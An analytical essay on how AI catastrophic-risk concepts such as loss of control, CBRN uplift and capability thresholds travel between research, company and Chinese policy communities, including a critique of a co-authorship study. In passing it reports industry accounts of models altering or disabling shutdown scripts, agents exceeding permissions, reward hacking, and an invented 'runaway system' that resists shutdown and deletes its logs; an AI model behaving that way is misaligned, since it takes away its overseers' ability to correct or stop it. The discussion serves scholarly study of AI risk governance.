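# How Catastrophic-Risk Concepts Spread Between AI Research Communities and Change Along the Way

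## The research communities and documents involved

Loss of control, CBRN uplift and dangerous-capability thresholds are three concepts that researchers, companies and governments use to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.) Each concept began in a small community and now appears in company policies, laws, national standards and summit texts.

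The phrase "loss of control" can refer to very different events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think such a scenario could end in human extinction. The phrase also appears in the heading of a principle in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. There the committee singles out AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) whose behaviour gets out of control. The framework's list of agent risks starts with agents that call tools or access resources beyond their permissions.

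Elsewhere in the same framework, TC260 also warns that AI might escape human control altogether, so the contrast between West and East is not clean. The framework covers both an AI takeover and a badly configured software assistant, and readers cannot tell from the phrase alone which one the drafters meant.

People who use the same word may be agreeing to different things. If two governments sign a statement about preventing loss of control, one might consider the job done once companies restrict what their agents can access, while the other thinks it has barely started, and neither would be acting in bad faith. "Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise as AI changes work, institutions and society, and they warn readers that the EU AI Act uses it for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

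### The three concepts

Loss of control means humans losing the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems. Documents differ on how severe and how permanent the loss must be to qualify.

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with using only the tools they already have. CBRN uplift refers to tasks that involve making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers can estimate uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who have, for example, only an internet connection.

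A dangerous-capability threshold, or capability threshold for short, is a stated level of model ability at which a developer promises to act. A typical promise is to tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use if a model can meaningfully help novices make and deploy CBRN weapons. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that would enable severe harm.

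Two other measures share the word "threshold". A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm that someone has declared unacceptable. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, regardless of what the model can do.

### AI safety and AI ethics

The AI safety community works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), severe misuse and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human existence. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into an engineering agenda. Its five problems include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the intended task, and scalable oversight, which later came to mean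 the difficulty of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

Safety researchers publish at large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and at the smaller SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning), but much of their discussion happens elsewhere. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual community outside universities, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

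Roughly speaking, this community is persuaded by experiments on models, benchmark scores and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). For systems that do not exist yet, it has to rely on argument and forecasts. Reputation also matters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes explicit verification rules, partly to remedy the heavy reliance on trust that Ahmed and colleagues observed.

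People disagree about what counts as AI safety. An earlier brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, treated it as mainly technical research on unintended behaviour and excluded legal, political and social research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the broadest definition, which includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. They argue that it doesn't match how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. It would also make most of AI ethics part of AI safety, which is not how either group usually describes itself.

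AI ethics researchers start from harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions and automated systems that nobody is accountable for. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) describes how the field grew out of longer traditions of studying algorithms in society and gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The field's evidence includes measurements of bias in data and models, interviews, fieldwork, and participatory research with the people affected.

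Roytburg and Miller describe each community's standing complaint about the other. Critics of AI safety say that a focus on extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. The AI safety community raises the engineering objection that a call for "justice" is hard to turn into a change in a model's architecture or training.

The communities also differ over evidence, though less than one might expect. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in technical, sociotechnical, governance and philosophical work, asking how useful they found studies with human participants compared with methods such as automated benchmarks. For serious, present-day risks, sociotechnical researchers favoured human studies by 0.74 points on the rating scale. Technical researchers also favoured them, but by about 0.32 points less. Some interviewees preferred randomised uplift trials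 to other human studies, and a preference for experiments that produce numbers may partly explain why the concept of uplift has spread so well between communities.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which is meant to bring the two communities together, so the respondents are probably more open to mixing than their colleagues. More than nine in ten respondents worked in North America or Europe. One governance researcher felt that even this conference favored the safety side, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

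### Weapons, accidents and national security

Biosecurity specialists try to protect people, animals and plants from pathogens and toxins, whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Arms-control specialists try to keep states and armed groups from acquiring or using biological and chemical weapons. Both groups work with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and the regular meetings of the treaties' member countries. They rely on laboratory results, government declarations, inspection reports and secret intelligence, which AI researchers rarely handle. This evidence is uneven, since only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate.

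Safety engineers come from industries where accidents kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. They study how parts, operators and procedures combine to produce a failure. They present their evidence as hazard analyses, probability estimates or safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Standards committees turn these practices into documents that companies can follow and auditors can use to check compliance. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer people in this kind of job, who run systems that contain AI, a structured way to think about loss of control. AI developers have adopted only some of the engineers' methods. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies' frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

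National-security analysts study what a hostile state, an armed group or a system under nobody's control could do to a country. They write for governments, often from think tanks, using threat models, scenarios and available intelligence. Much of their planning concerns events that have never happened, so they may take a credible pathway to disaster seriously even when nobody can estimate its frequency. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, has taken a similar approach to loss of control. Its researchers compared how the term is used in AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and proposed grades from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control so that governments could start preparing.

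### China's policy and technical circles

In China the roles of researcher and policy adviser overlap more. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main conduits for policy ideas, often with direct access to senior leaders. Concern about AI safety began there with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. This concern gained standing when prominent Chinese figures took part in the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

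The most important institutions for this subject are Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a joint network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. The association represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Some of its members test models, but as of mid-2025 the association itself did not. According to Singer and colleagues, the members' tests range from checking for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

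These circles regularly link AI safety to economic development. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a blue book on AI safety governance, says industry can grow well only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". TC260's framework likewise makes promoting innovation its first priority. The framework cites industry reports as evidence of unexpected autonomous behaviour, including cases in which models altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working.

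The committee drafted that framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. On the day of the framework's release, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks that researchers at the US developer Anthropic had been warning about. That claim of partial overlap seems accurate.

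### What the documents do and whom they bind

| Type of document | What it does | Example | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Proposes a definition or reports a result | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | No |
| Company framework | Sets out which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do about them | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A company's own promise, which it can revise |
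| Law | Creates duties | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Yes, for those within its scope |
| Code of practice | Shows developers a way to meet their legal duties | EU Code of Practice | Signing is voluntary; the duties behind it are law |
| Technical standard or national framework | Lists risks and countermeasures | Framework 3.0 from TC260 | Framework 3.0 is guidance; a standard can become binding if a law requires it |
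| Summit declaration | Records what governments say they agree on | Bletchley Declaration | Politically, not legally |
| Scientific assessment | Summarises evidence for policymakers | The report by Bengio and colleagues | No |

Several of these categories overlap. A developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models is usually called a frontier safety framework. These frameworks started as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now attaches transparency requirements to them. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary text based on a binding one, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. South Korea also has a law, but the requirements that Bengio and colleagues describe concern "high-impact" AI in critical sectors rather than catastrophic risk as such.

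Guidance can also have force without being law. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Chinese developers therefore have reason to take it seriously.

It is hard to know whether companies keep voluntary promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that companies had fulfilled earlier commitments unevenly, and they note that outsiders have so far done little to assess compliance with the frameworks.

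More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment. Those experts gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses a particular policy. The inclusion of a definition in the report therefore does not mean that China or any other government has accepted it.

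### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Most of the international events below appear in Bengio and colleagues, and Xinhua gives the sequence of the Chinese frameworks.

- **November 2023:** The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, produces the Bletchley Declaration and the mandate for the International AI Safety Report.
- **May 2024:** At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 developers promise to publish frontier safety frameworks.
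- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** TC260 publishes the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **December 2024:** The AI Industry Alliance of China releases voluntary pledges by 17 Chinese companies.
- **January 2025:** The first International AI Safety Report appears.
- **February 2025:** Paris hosts the AI Action Summit, and the China AI Safety and Development Association launches alongside it.
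- **May 2025:** Scientists from several countries publish the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda for AI safety.
- **July 2025:** The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears.
- **September 2025:** TC260 publishes Framework 2.0.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **February 2026:** The second International AI Safety Report appears, and India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- **July 2026:** A new edition of the research agenda, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.
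- **September 2026:** TC260 releases Framework 3.0 in Jinan, at the opening of what China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) calls China Cybersecurity Week.

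## How to tell that a concept has moved and changed

TC260 published its first AI safety framework ten months after the Bletchley summit. The timing is consistent with borrowing but doesn't establish it. Even if we could prove that the drafters had read the Bletchley Declaration, we still wouldn't know which parts of it they took. Anyone tracing a concept has to ask where it came from and, separately, whether it has changed.

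### The word, the meaning and the job

A concept's word, meaning and job can spread separately. The word is the label, the meaning is the set of conditions something must satisfy for the label to apply, and the job is the concept's practical function, such as triggering a duty or stopping a product release.

A concept's job is the easiest of these to overlook. In *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026), Samadi argues that test scores carry no public weight until a document specifies which decisions they can justify. If two companies describe a capability threshold in identical words, but one must then hold back its model while the other only has to write a report, they share a word and its meaning but have different concepts in practice.

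Security diplomacy offers a real case in which all three came apart. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), follows the idea of "common security" from Cold War Europe to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme set out the idea in 1982, and Acharya lists four features:

- a rejection of adversarial, balance-of-power approaches
- a preference for inclusive, multilateral arrangements
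- an emphasis on reassurance, through arms control and similar measures
- a link between security at home and security abroad

Western scholars and Southeast Asian think tanks reworked this European concept under a new name, "cooperative security". They kept its inclusiveness and its rejection of deterrence but dropped its legalistic measures and its link to domestic politics. The concept was also put to a milder use. The European arrangements imposed binding obligations and allowed intrusive verification, while the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994, relied on voluntary compliance.

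Five outcomes cover most of what can happen to a meaning:

- Kept: the later definition covers the same cases as the earlier one.
- Narrowed: it covers only some of those cases.
- Widened: it covers all of them and others besides.
- Replaced: the word or the job survives, but mostly different conditions now define it.
- Dropped: a later document that had reason to use the concept contains nothing corresponding to it.

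The same labels work for words and jobs, with a little stretching. "Cooperative" replaced "common", for instance.

A definition usually covers more when it gets shorter. If a definition of loss of control requires the loss to be permanent and a later drafter deletes that condition, the new definition covers more events. Adding a condition reduces what the definition covers, unless the drafter joins it to the others with "or". Drafters may also delete one condition and add another, so that each definition covers cases the other misses. It is then better to record both changes than to label the new definition as simply narrower or wider.

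### Evidence of borrowing

Evidence of borrowing is stronger the more surprising it would be if nobody had borrowed anything. Forty identical words in a row are therefore stronger evidence than a later date, which wouldn't be surprising.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it establishes | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The later drafters could have known the earlier text | Every later text passes this test |
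| Shared vocabulary | Both groups use the same terms | The whole field may use them, or a translator may have chosen them |
| Citation | The drafters knew of the source | They may cite it for some other point |
| Shared authors | Somebody could have carried the idea across | That person may have had no say over the definition |
| Copied wording | The drafters worked from the same text, directly or at some remove | Both may have copied a third document |
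| Stated acknowledgement | A participant names the source | Memory fails, and people have reasons to flatter or conceal |

The ranking is rough, and a long copied passage could easily outweigh a vague acknowledgement in a speech. Network measures such as co-authorship counts rank with shared authors because they show an opportunity to borrow.

A case from intellectual history shows how little we can conclude from the top two rows. Edward Said, in *Reflections on Exile and Other Essays*, suggests that Frantz Fanon, the theorist of anti-colonial revolt, had read the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács. A full French translation of Lukács's *History and Class Consciousness* came out in 1961, the year Fanon wrote *The Wretched of the Earth*, and both books center on an opposition between subject and object. Said admits that the evidence is "not firm". Fanon had already used Hegel's version of this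 opposition in a 1952 book, and Lukács also drew on Hegel, so the resemblance could exist even if Fanon never read the translation.

Acharya has better evidence for the Asian case. Gareth Evans, then Australia's foreign minister, proposed a European-style security body for Asia in 1990, and Acharya interviewed Evans's former private secretary before concluding that the Palme report had inspired the proposal. Acharya also identified and interviewed the official who connected a 1993 Japanese proposal to earlier work by Southeast Asian think tanks. Interviews held a decade after the events have weaknesses, but they can establish how an idea spread when dates and vocabulary only suggest it.

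To show that a resemblance is the result of borrowing, a researcher must rule out four other explanations. The simplest is independent invention, since people who face the same problem often reach similar answers, particularly if the problem leaves few options. Shared details that the problem did not require, such as an unusual number, an unusual order in a list or the same mistake, are stronger evidence of borrowing.

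A common source is harder to rule out because it produces the same copied wording as direct borrowing. Researchers have to search for a third text older than both, and they may not find it if it was a private briefing or an unpublished draft.

Similar concepts in AI research may arise because several groups observed the same model behaviour, an explanation that historians of ideas rarely have to consider. TC260's drafters cite industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts. A European committee reading those reports could write a very similar clause without having seen the Chinese text.

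Translation can create a resemblance or hide one. The Chinese word *shikong* (失控) usually becomes "loss of control" in English, but Chinese writers also use it for machines, agents and situations that get out of control. An English reader may therefore see a technical term from AI safety where the drafters used an ordinary word. If a translator renders a borrowed term with a new phrase, the reader may miss the borrowing. Comparing the original texts helps catch both errors, though it won't settle which sense a drafter intended.

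### What four theories predict

Even good evidence that a concept was borrowed does not explain why some parts of it survive and others disappear. Four theories offer explanations, and each makes different predictions.

**Boundary objects.** *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and the environment. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping trips and wanted to preserve California's nature, while trappers wanted payment. The museum worked even though these groups never agreed on a theory.

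Star and Griesemer argue that the groups cooperated through boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for everyone to recognise. These objects are loosely structured in common use and tightly structured when one group uses them for its own work. For example, collectors and biologists used maps with the same outline of California, but collectors filled it with trails and campsites and biologists with ecological zones. Grinnell also gave collectors a form for recording each animal, which standardised how they worked without requiring them to learn biology or change their reasons for collecting.

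This theory predicts that groups will keep using the same word with different meanings, and that these differences won't necessarily shrink over time. It also predicts that procedures will spread further than the beliefs behind them. For example, groups that disagree about which danger matters might still easily adopt the same dangerous-capability evaluation.

Ambiguity alone doesn't make a word a boundary object. In a later article, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star objected that users of the concept had concentrated on its flexibility and neglected both the practical needs of the work and the movement between loose common use and tailored local use. A phrase that two governments interpret differently qualifies only if they are getting some work done with it.

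Said's 1983 essay on travelling theory, quoted in *Traveling with Said (in 2013)* (Oboe, 2014), describes four stages in the movement of an idea. The idea has a point of origin, crosses a distance, meets conditions of acceptance or resistance, and changes to some extent through its new uses. Said's example was Lukács's theory of reification, roughly the claim that capitalism turns human relations into things. Lukács developed it while taking part in revolutionary upheaval in Hungary. By the time Lucien Goldmann in Paris and Raymond Williams in Cambridge took it up, it had become a way of interpreting books.

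The first version of the theory therefore predicts that an idea that began as a demand for action will become tame and respectable, with its vocabulary more or less intact. In a later essay, Said found this account incomplete. The philosopher Theodor Adorno accepted Lukács's diagnosis but refused its hopeful resolution. Fanon, if Said is right about the connection, made the opposition harsher by moving it to colonial Algeria.

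This correction improves the historical account but weakens the prediction. If an idea can become either milder or more forceful as it spreads, almost any result fits the prediction unless someone specifies in advance which conditions lead to which outcome. The advice to look at an idea's force as well as its content is still useful. For example, a standard could copy a definition of catastrophic risk from a campaign document with every condition intact, but leave out the campaign's demand that people stop certain activities.

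**Norm localisation.** Acharya gives the borrowers a larger role. In localisation, local actors actively rebuild a foreign idea until it fits their existing beliefs and practices. Acharya's account includes conditions that make this likely:

- the existing order is still legitimate but seems inadequate to new problems
- credible insiders support the idea
- the idea has parts that people can graft onto local practice
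- borrowing promises to raise the standing of local institutions

ASEAN's members at first resisted common security. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later said that one couldn't simply transplant European institutions to Asia. Common security gained support once local think tanks promoted a version that suited ASEAN's informal habits and gave ASEAN a leading role. A later proposal, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the rule against interfering in members' internal affairs. It was closer to what powerful outside states wanted, but it produced only weak policy instruments.

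Localisation makes the most testable prediction of the four. A researcher can list a borrower's existing commitments before reading the borrowed text, then predict that the borrower will drop the features that clash with them. For example, a standards committee used to managing permissions and incidents should keep the parts of "loss of control" that its procedures can handle. Acharya allows that localisation may, over a long period, lead to a foreign norm displacing the local one, so a single early document cannot settle whether the prediction holds.

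Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on international policy coordination, describes how governments facing technical problems they don't understand turn to networks of professionals with recognised expertise. Haas calls such a network an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. The governments' uncertainty often follows a crisis, and the experts interpret the problem for them. As the experts gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their interpretation becomes part of those institutions' routines.

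On this theory, a concept's meaning should arrive fairly complete, with its causal reasoning, in places where the experts have influence. Contributors to the same issue tried to test this by comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they weren't. One study, of postwar economic planning, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

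It is unclear how unified an epistemic community has to be. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), a study of how nuclear arms control spread from American experts to other countries, describes the experts as a collection of factions that shared common ground against various rivals. This description may also fit AI safety, whose researchers disagree about what the field includes. The theory has been tested on a narrower range of cases than its popularity suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most of the research had focused on groups of scientists and on single cases.

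The predictions differ most clearly over time. Suppose two governments adopt the same foreign definition of an AI risk, and researchers compare their documents five years later. Haas's account would predict similar definitions if the same experts advised both governments. If the definition is a boundary object, the two versions could remain very different while joint work continued. Under localisation, they could also differ, but each government's earlier institutions would explain how. Said's revised account predicts that each new situation will change the definition, but gives little indication of how.

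More than one theory can be right about the same case. For example, the Southeast Asian think tanks that localised common security were also a network of experts. Perhaps the most informative finding would be a feature of a concept that survived even though it clashed with local practice, because localisation would not easily explain its survival, but the influence of a group of experts might.

### An invented example of feature coding

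Feature coding makes these comparisons explicit. A coder splits the source definition into separate conditions and checks whether each later definition keeps, changes or drops them, and what it adds. Two shares summarise the result:

- share kept = source features that reappear unchanged ÷ all features in the source definition
- share added = new features ÷ all features in the later definition

The term, documents and definitions below are all invented.

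A research paper defines a "runaway system" as a general-purpose AI system that pursues goals its operators did not choose, resists shutdown and causes catastrophic harm, while humans permanently lose the ability to correct it. A company policy then defines it as a general-purpose AI system that, in testing, pursues goals its operators did not choose, resists shutdown and could cause catastrophic harm. A technical standard defines it as an AI agent that resists shutdown, exceeds its permissions, interrupts a service and leaves no record of its actions.

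| Feature in the research paper | Company policy | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI system | Kept | Changed to "AI agent" |
| Pursues goals its operators did not choose | Kept | Dropped |
| Resists shutdown | Kept | Kept |
| Causes catastrophic harm | Kept | Dropped |
| Humans lose the ability to correct it | Dropped | Dropped |
| The loss is permanent | Dropped | Dropped |
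| *New features* | Behaviour appears in testing | Exceeds permissions; interrupts a service; leaves no record |
| *Share kept* | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| *Share added* | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The company policy's definition is wider than the paper's because it includes systems that humans can still correct, but narrower because it excludes any system that behaved well in testing. The technical standard replaces the paper's meaning with a different one. An agent that ignored a stop command, broke into a payroll database, took the payroll service offline and deleted its logs would meet the standard's definition but fall far short of the paper's.

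If each document uses "runaway system" twelve times, the keyword counts will look like perfect continuity even if the term's meaning has changed. Keyword counts can also miss continuity when the wording changes. A search for "common security" in ASEAN's documents would miss the half of the concept that survived as "cooperative security".

The percentages do not measure what happens when someone finds a runaway system. If the company must cancel a release but an operator under the standard is asked to file an incident report, a coder has to record that difference separately.

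### Limits of the method

The percentages are less exact than they look, because careful coders can code the same two sentences differently. The paper's definition refers to a system that "causes" catastrophic harm, and the company's to one that "could cause" it. A stricter coder would mark that feature as changed, which would lower the company's share kept from 67% to 50%. Another coder might treat permanence and the inability to correct the system as one feature. The policy would then keep four of the source's five features, which would raise the share from 67% to 80%.

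It helps if coders settle the list of features before they read the later documents, work independently and publish their disagreements. They still have to decide whether every feature deserves equal weight. Someone worried about human extinction, for example, would probably give permanence more weight than the other five features combined.

Documents also don't reliably show what organizations do. A company may copy a demanding threshold and never run the test, or run strict tests that its policy doesn't mention. Even when a company follows its framework exactly, the framework may not determine whether a model is released. Samadi points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision on a release to the company's leadership, who may accept the remaining risk. Acharya partly avoids the problem by checking whether ASEAN took on new tasks and created new instruments. For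 AI, researchers could similarly check for delayed releases, inspections and incident reports, though many of these are confidential.

A concept's absence from a document is the hardest evidence to interpret. The drafters may have rejected the concept, or they may have left it out because another document covers it or because it lies outside their remit. An earlier draft that contained the concept would be much better evidence of rejection than its absence alone.

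Borrowers may also conceal a foreign source so that an idea can succeed at home. Acharya reports that Evans stopped comparing the Asian proposal to the European model out of sensitivity to ASEAN's reaction, and that the regional think tanks made outsiders' proposals look like local initiatives. Acharya also cites a study of Soviet defence specialists who supported the Western idea of non-provocative defence and revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history, partly to avoid appearing to borrow from the West.

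## What publication, co-authorship and document counts show

Co-authorship ranks in the middle of the types of evidence because it shows only that someone could have carried an idea from one group to another. In the largest co-authorship study in this field, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community. That figure probably overstates the divide, mainly because of how they labelled the researchers.

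### Sorting papers into safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller collected the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve venues, 102,329 papers in all. Four venues cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three (AIES, FAccT and SaTML) are specialist meetings for safety and ethics researchers.

They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and kept every paper that matched at least one. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. So they added a second filter, in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and judged whether safety or ethics was the main topic. Two annotators rechecked 120 of these decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. The keywords had cut the collection to under 12,000 papers,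 and the model cut it to 6,442, written by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1, one with only ethics keywords scores 0, and anything in between is mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. An author's score combines the scores of that author's papers.

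### A network of six authors

A network of six researchers can illustrate the measures. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal work on safety, and each has written papers with the other two. Dee, Eve and Fay work on ethics and have done the same. Cal and Dee have also written a paper together. The network then has seven co-authorship ties, with three within safety, three within ethics and one between the two fields.

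**Homophily** is the share of ties that join members of the same community, here 6 out of 7, or 86%. The figure for each community is lower because both calculations include the tie between Cal and Dee, who belong to different communities. Of the four ties that involve a safety researcher, three, or 75%, join two safety researchers.

**Path length** is the number of ties between two people. Ann is three steps from Fay, through Cal and Dee. A weighted version treats frequent co-authors as closer, so two people with four joint papers are a quarter as far apart as two people with one. Reachability is the share of pairs within a given number of steps of each other. Five of the nine safety–ethics pairs are within two steps.

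**Bridge concentration** is the share of shortest paths between the communities that run through the best-connected authors. Here those are Cal and Dee, who have three co-authors each, while everyone else has two. All nine shortest paths between safety and ethics authors include Cal or Dee, counting paths that start or end with them. If Cal left the field, no path between the communities would remain, and homophily would rise to 100%.

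A **null model** is a random network used for comparison. One version keeps the seven ties and assigns the six labels at random. Homophily would then average 40%, so 86% is well above chance. But Cal and Dee would still be on 87% of the paths between people with different labels, because the ties are the same. The 100% actually observed is therefore much weaker evidence of a divide than it seems. Another version keeps each author's number of co-authors and rewires the ties at random.

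### The real network

Roytburg and Miller applied these measures to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Two groups of about equal size that mixed at random would score about 50%, so authors do tend to stay within their own group.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking those that shared an author. Homophily there was 71.2%. They attribute the lower figure to a few bridge authors, who connect otherwise unlinked papers by writing one with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers. Only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper went to another safety paper, which is hard to reconcile with the "schism" in their abstract.

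The path lengths are also less clear-cut than the abstract suggests. Average distances within and between the communities were similar, though cross-community pairs tended to be somewhat farther apart. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The share was 23.6% for safety–safety pairs but only 15.0% for ethics–ethics pairs, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from elsewhere in ethics. At seven steps, the gap between within-community and cross-community pairs was no longer statistically significant.

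| Measure | Observed | Random labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-community paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Cross-community paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The same for the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

According to the abstract, 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the underlying figures are for authors. If labels were assigned at random, the top 5% of authors would still account for 86.4% of the paths. So the concentration comes mostly from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have many co-authors, and much less from anything specific to safety and ethics.

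Roytburg and Miller also call the cross-community links extremely fragile, and write that these links decay faster than in the null models when the best-connected authors leave. Their numbers don't support this, since the top 5%'s share fell by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 with random labels and 59 with rewired ties.

The top 1% is still useful for tracing a concept because it includes only about 46 people. A researcher could read all their papers and see which ideas they carried from one community to another.

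### How the labels build in part of the split

An author's label comes from their papers, including co-authored ones, so two people who write together will look more alike than they otherwise would. Suppose Cal has written one safety paper alone and one ethics paper with Dee. Half of Cal's score comes from the joint paper, which pulls Cal's label towards Dee's. The effect is largest for authors with only two or three papers, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for it. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only the papers they didn't write together. The paper network avoids the problem because each paper's label comes from its own words, so 71.2% is probably the better estimate.

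It is also unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors. They count 51% of authors in the network as mixed, but describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics. Under their strict labels, an exclusively safety author and an exclusively ethics author could never share a paper, since the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. The three homophily figures are arithmetically consistent only if every tie counted joins members of just two groups. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to safety or ethics, but they don't give the rule they used.

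Only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed. People who publish more have more chances to match both keyword lists, so some of the mixing may be noise. Some may also be real, in which case the most active researchers are the least divided.

The keywords create a more basic problem for these three concepts. "Loss of control" and "dangerous capabilities evaluation" are both on the safety list. If an ethics researcher borrows either phrase, the paper becomes mixed, so the borrowing changes the label that was supposed to detect it. Neither list contains "uplift" or any term for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The nearest entries are "AI weaponization", "AI misuse" and "dual-use AI". "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords, so a paper about regulating catastrophic risk will tend to look like a bridge even if everyone who wrote it belongs to the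 safety community.

Removing single-paper authors excludes 78% of the people in the filtered collection. Roytburg and Miller had a sound reason to remove them, because the results would otherwise largely reflect how many such authors each community had. But this also removes people like a biologist who helps with one paper on weapons risk and then goes back to biology, who might have carried a concept between communities.

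The counts exclude preprints because these have not passed peer review and often reappear later as conference papers. That seems reasonable, but it suits one community better than the other, because much of the AI safety community's discussion happens outside academic venues and conference proceedings capture only part of it. The counts also exclude companies' frameworks and test reports, where capability thresholds mostly appear.

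Even a perfect co-authorship network would miss a lot of borrowing. If Eve reads Ann's paper and copies its definition, that adds no tie to the network. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and say they measured social separation, which need not mean a lack of intellectual exchange. They preferred co-authorship to citations partly because citations have a direction and don't always signal influence. But direction is useful for tracing a concept, because a citation at least points from the later text to the earlier one.

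### The distraction and scoping arguments

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments lie behind the separation.

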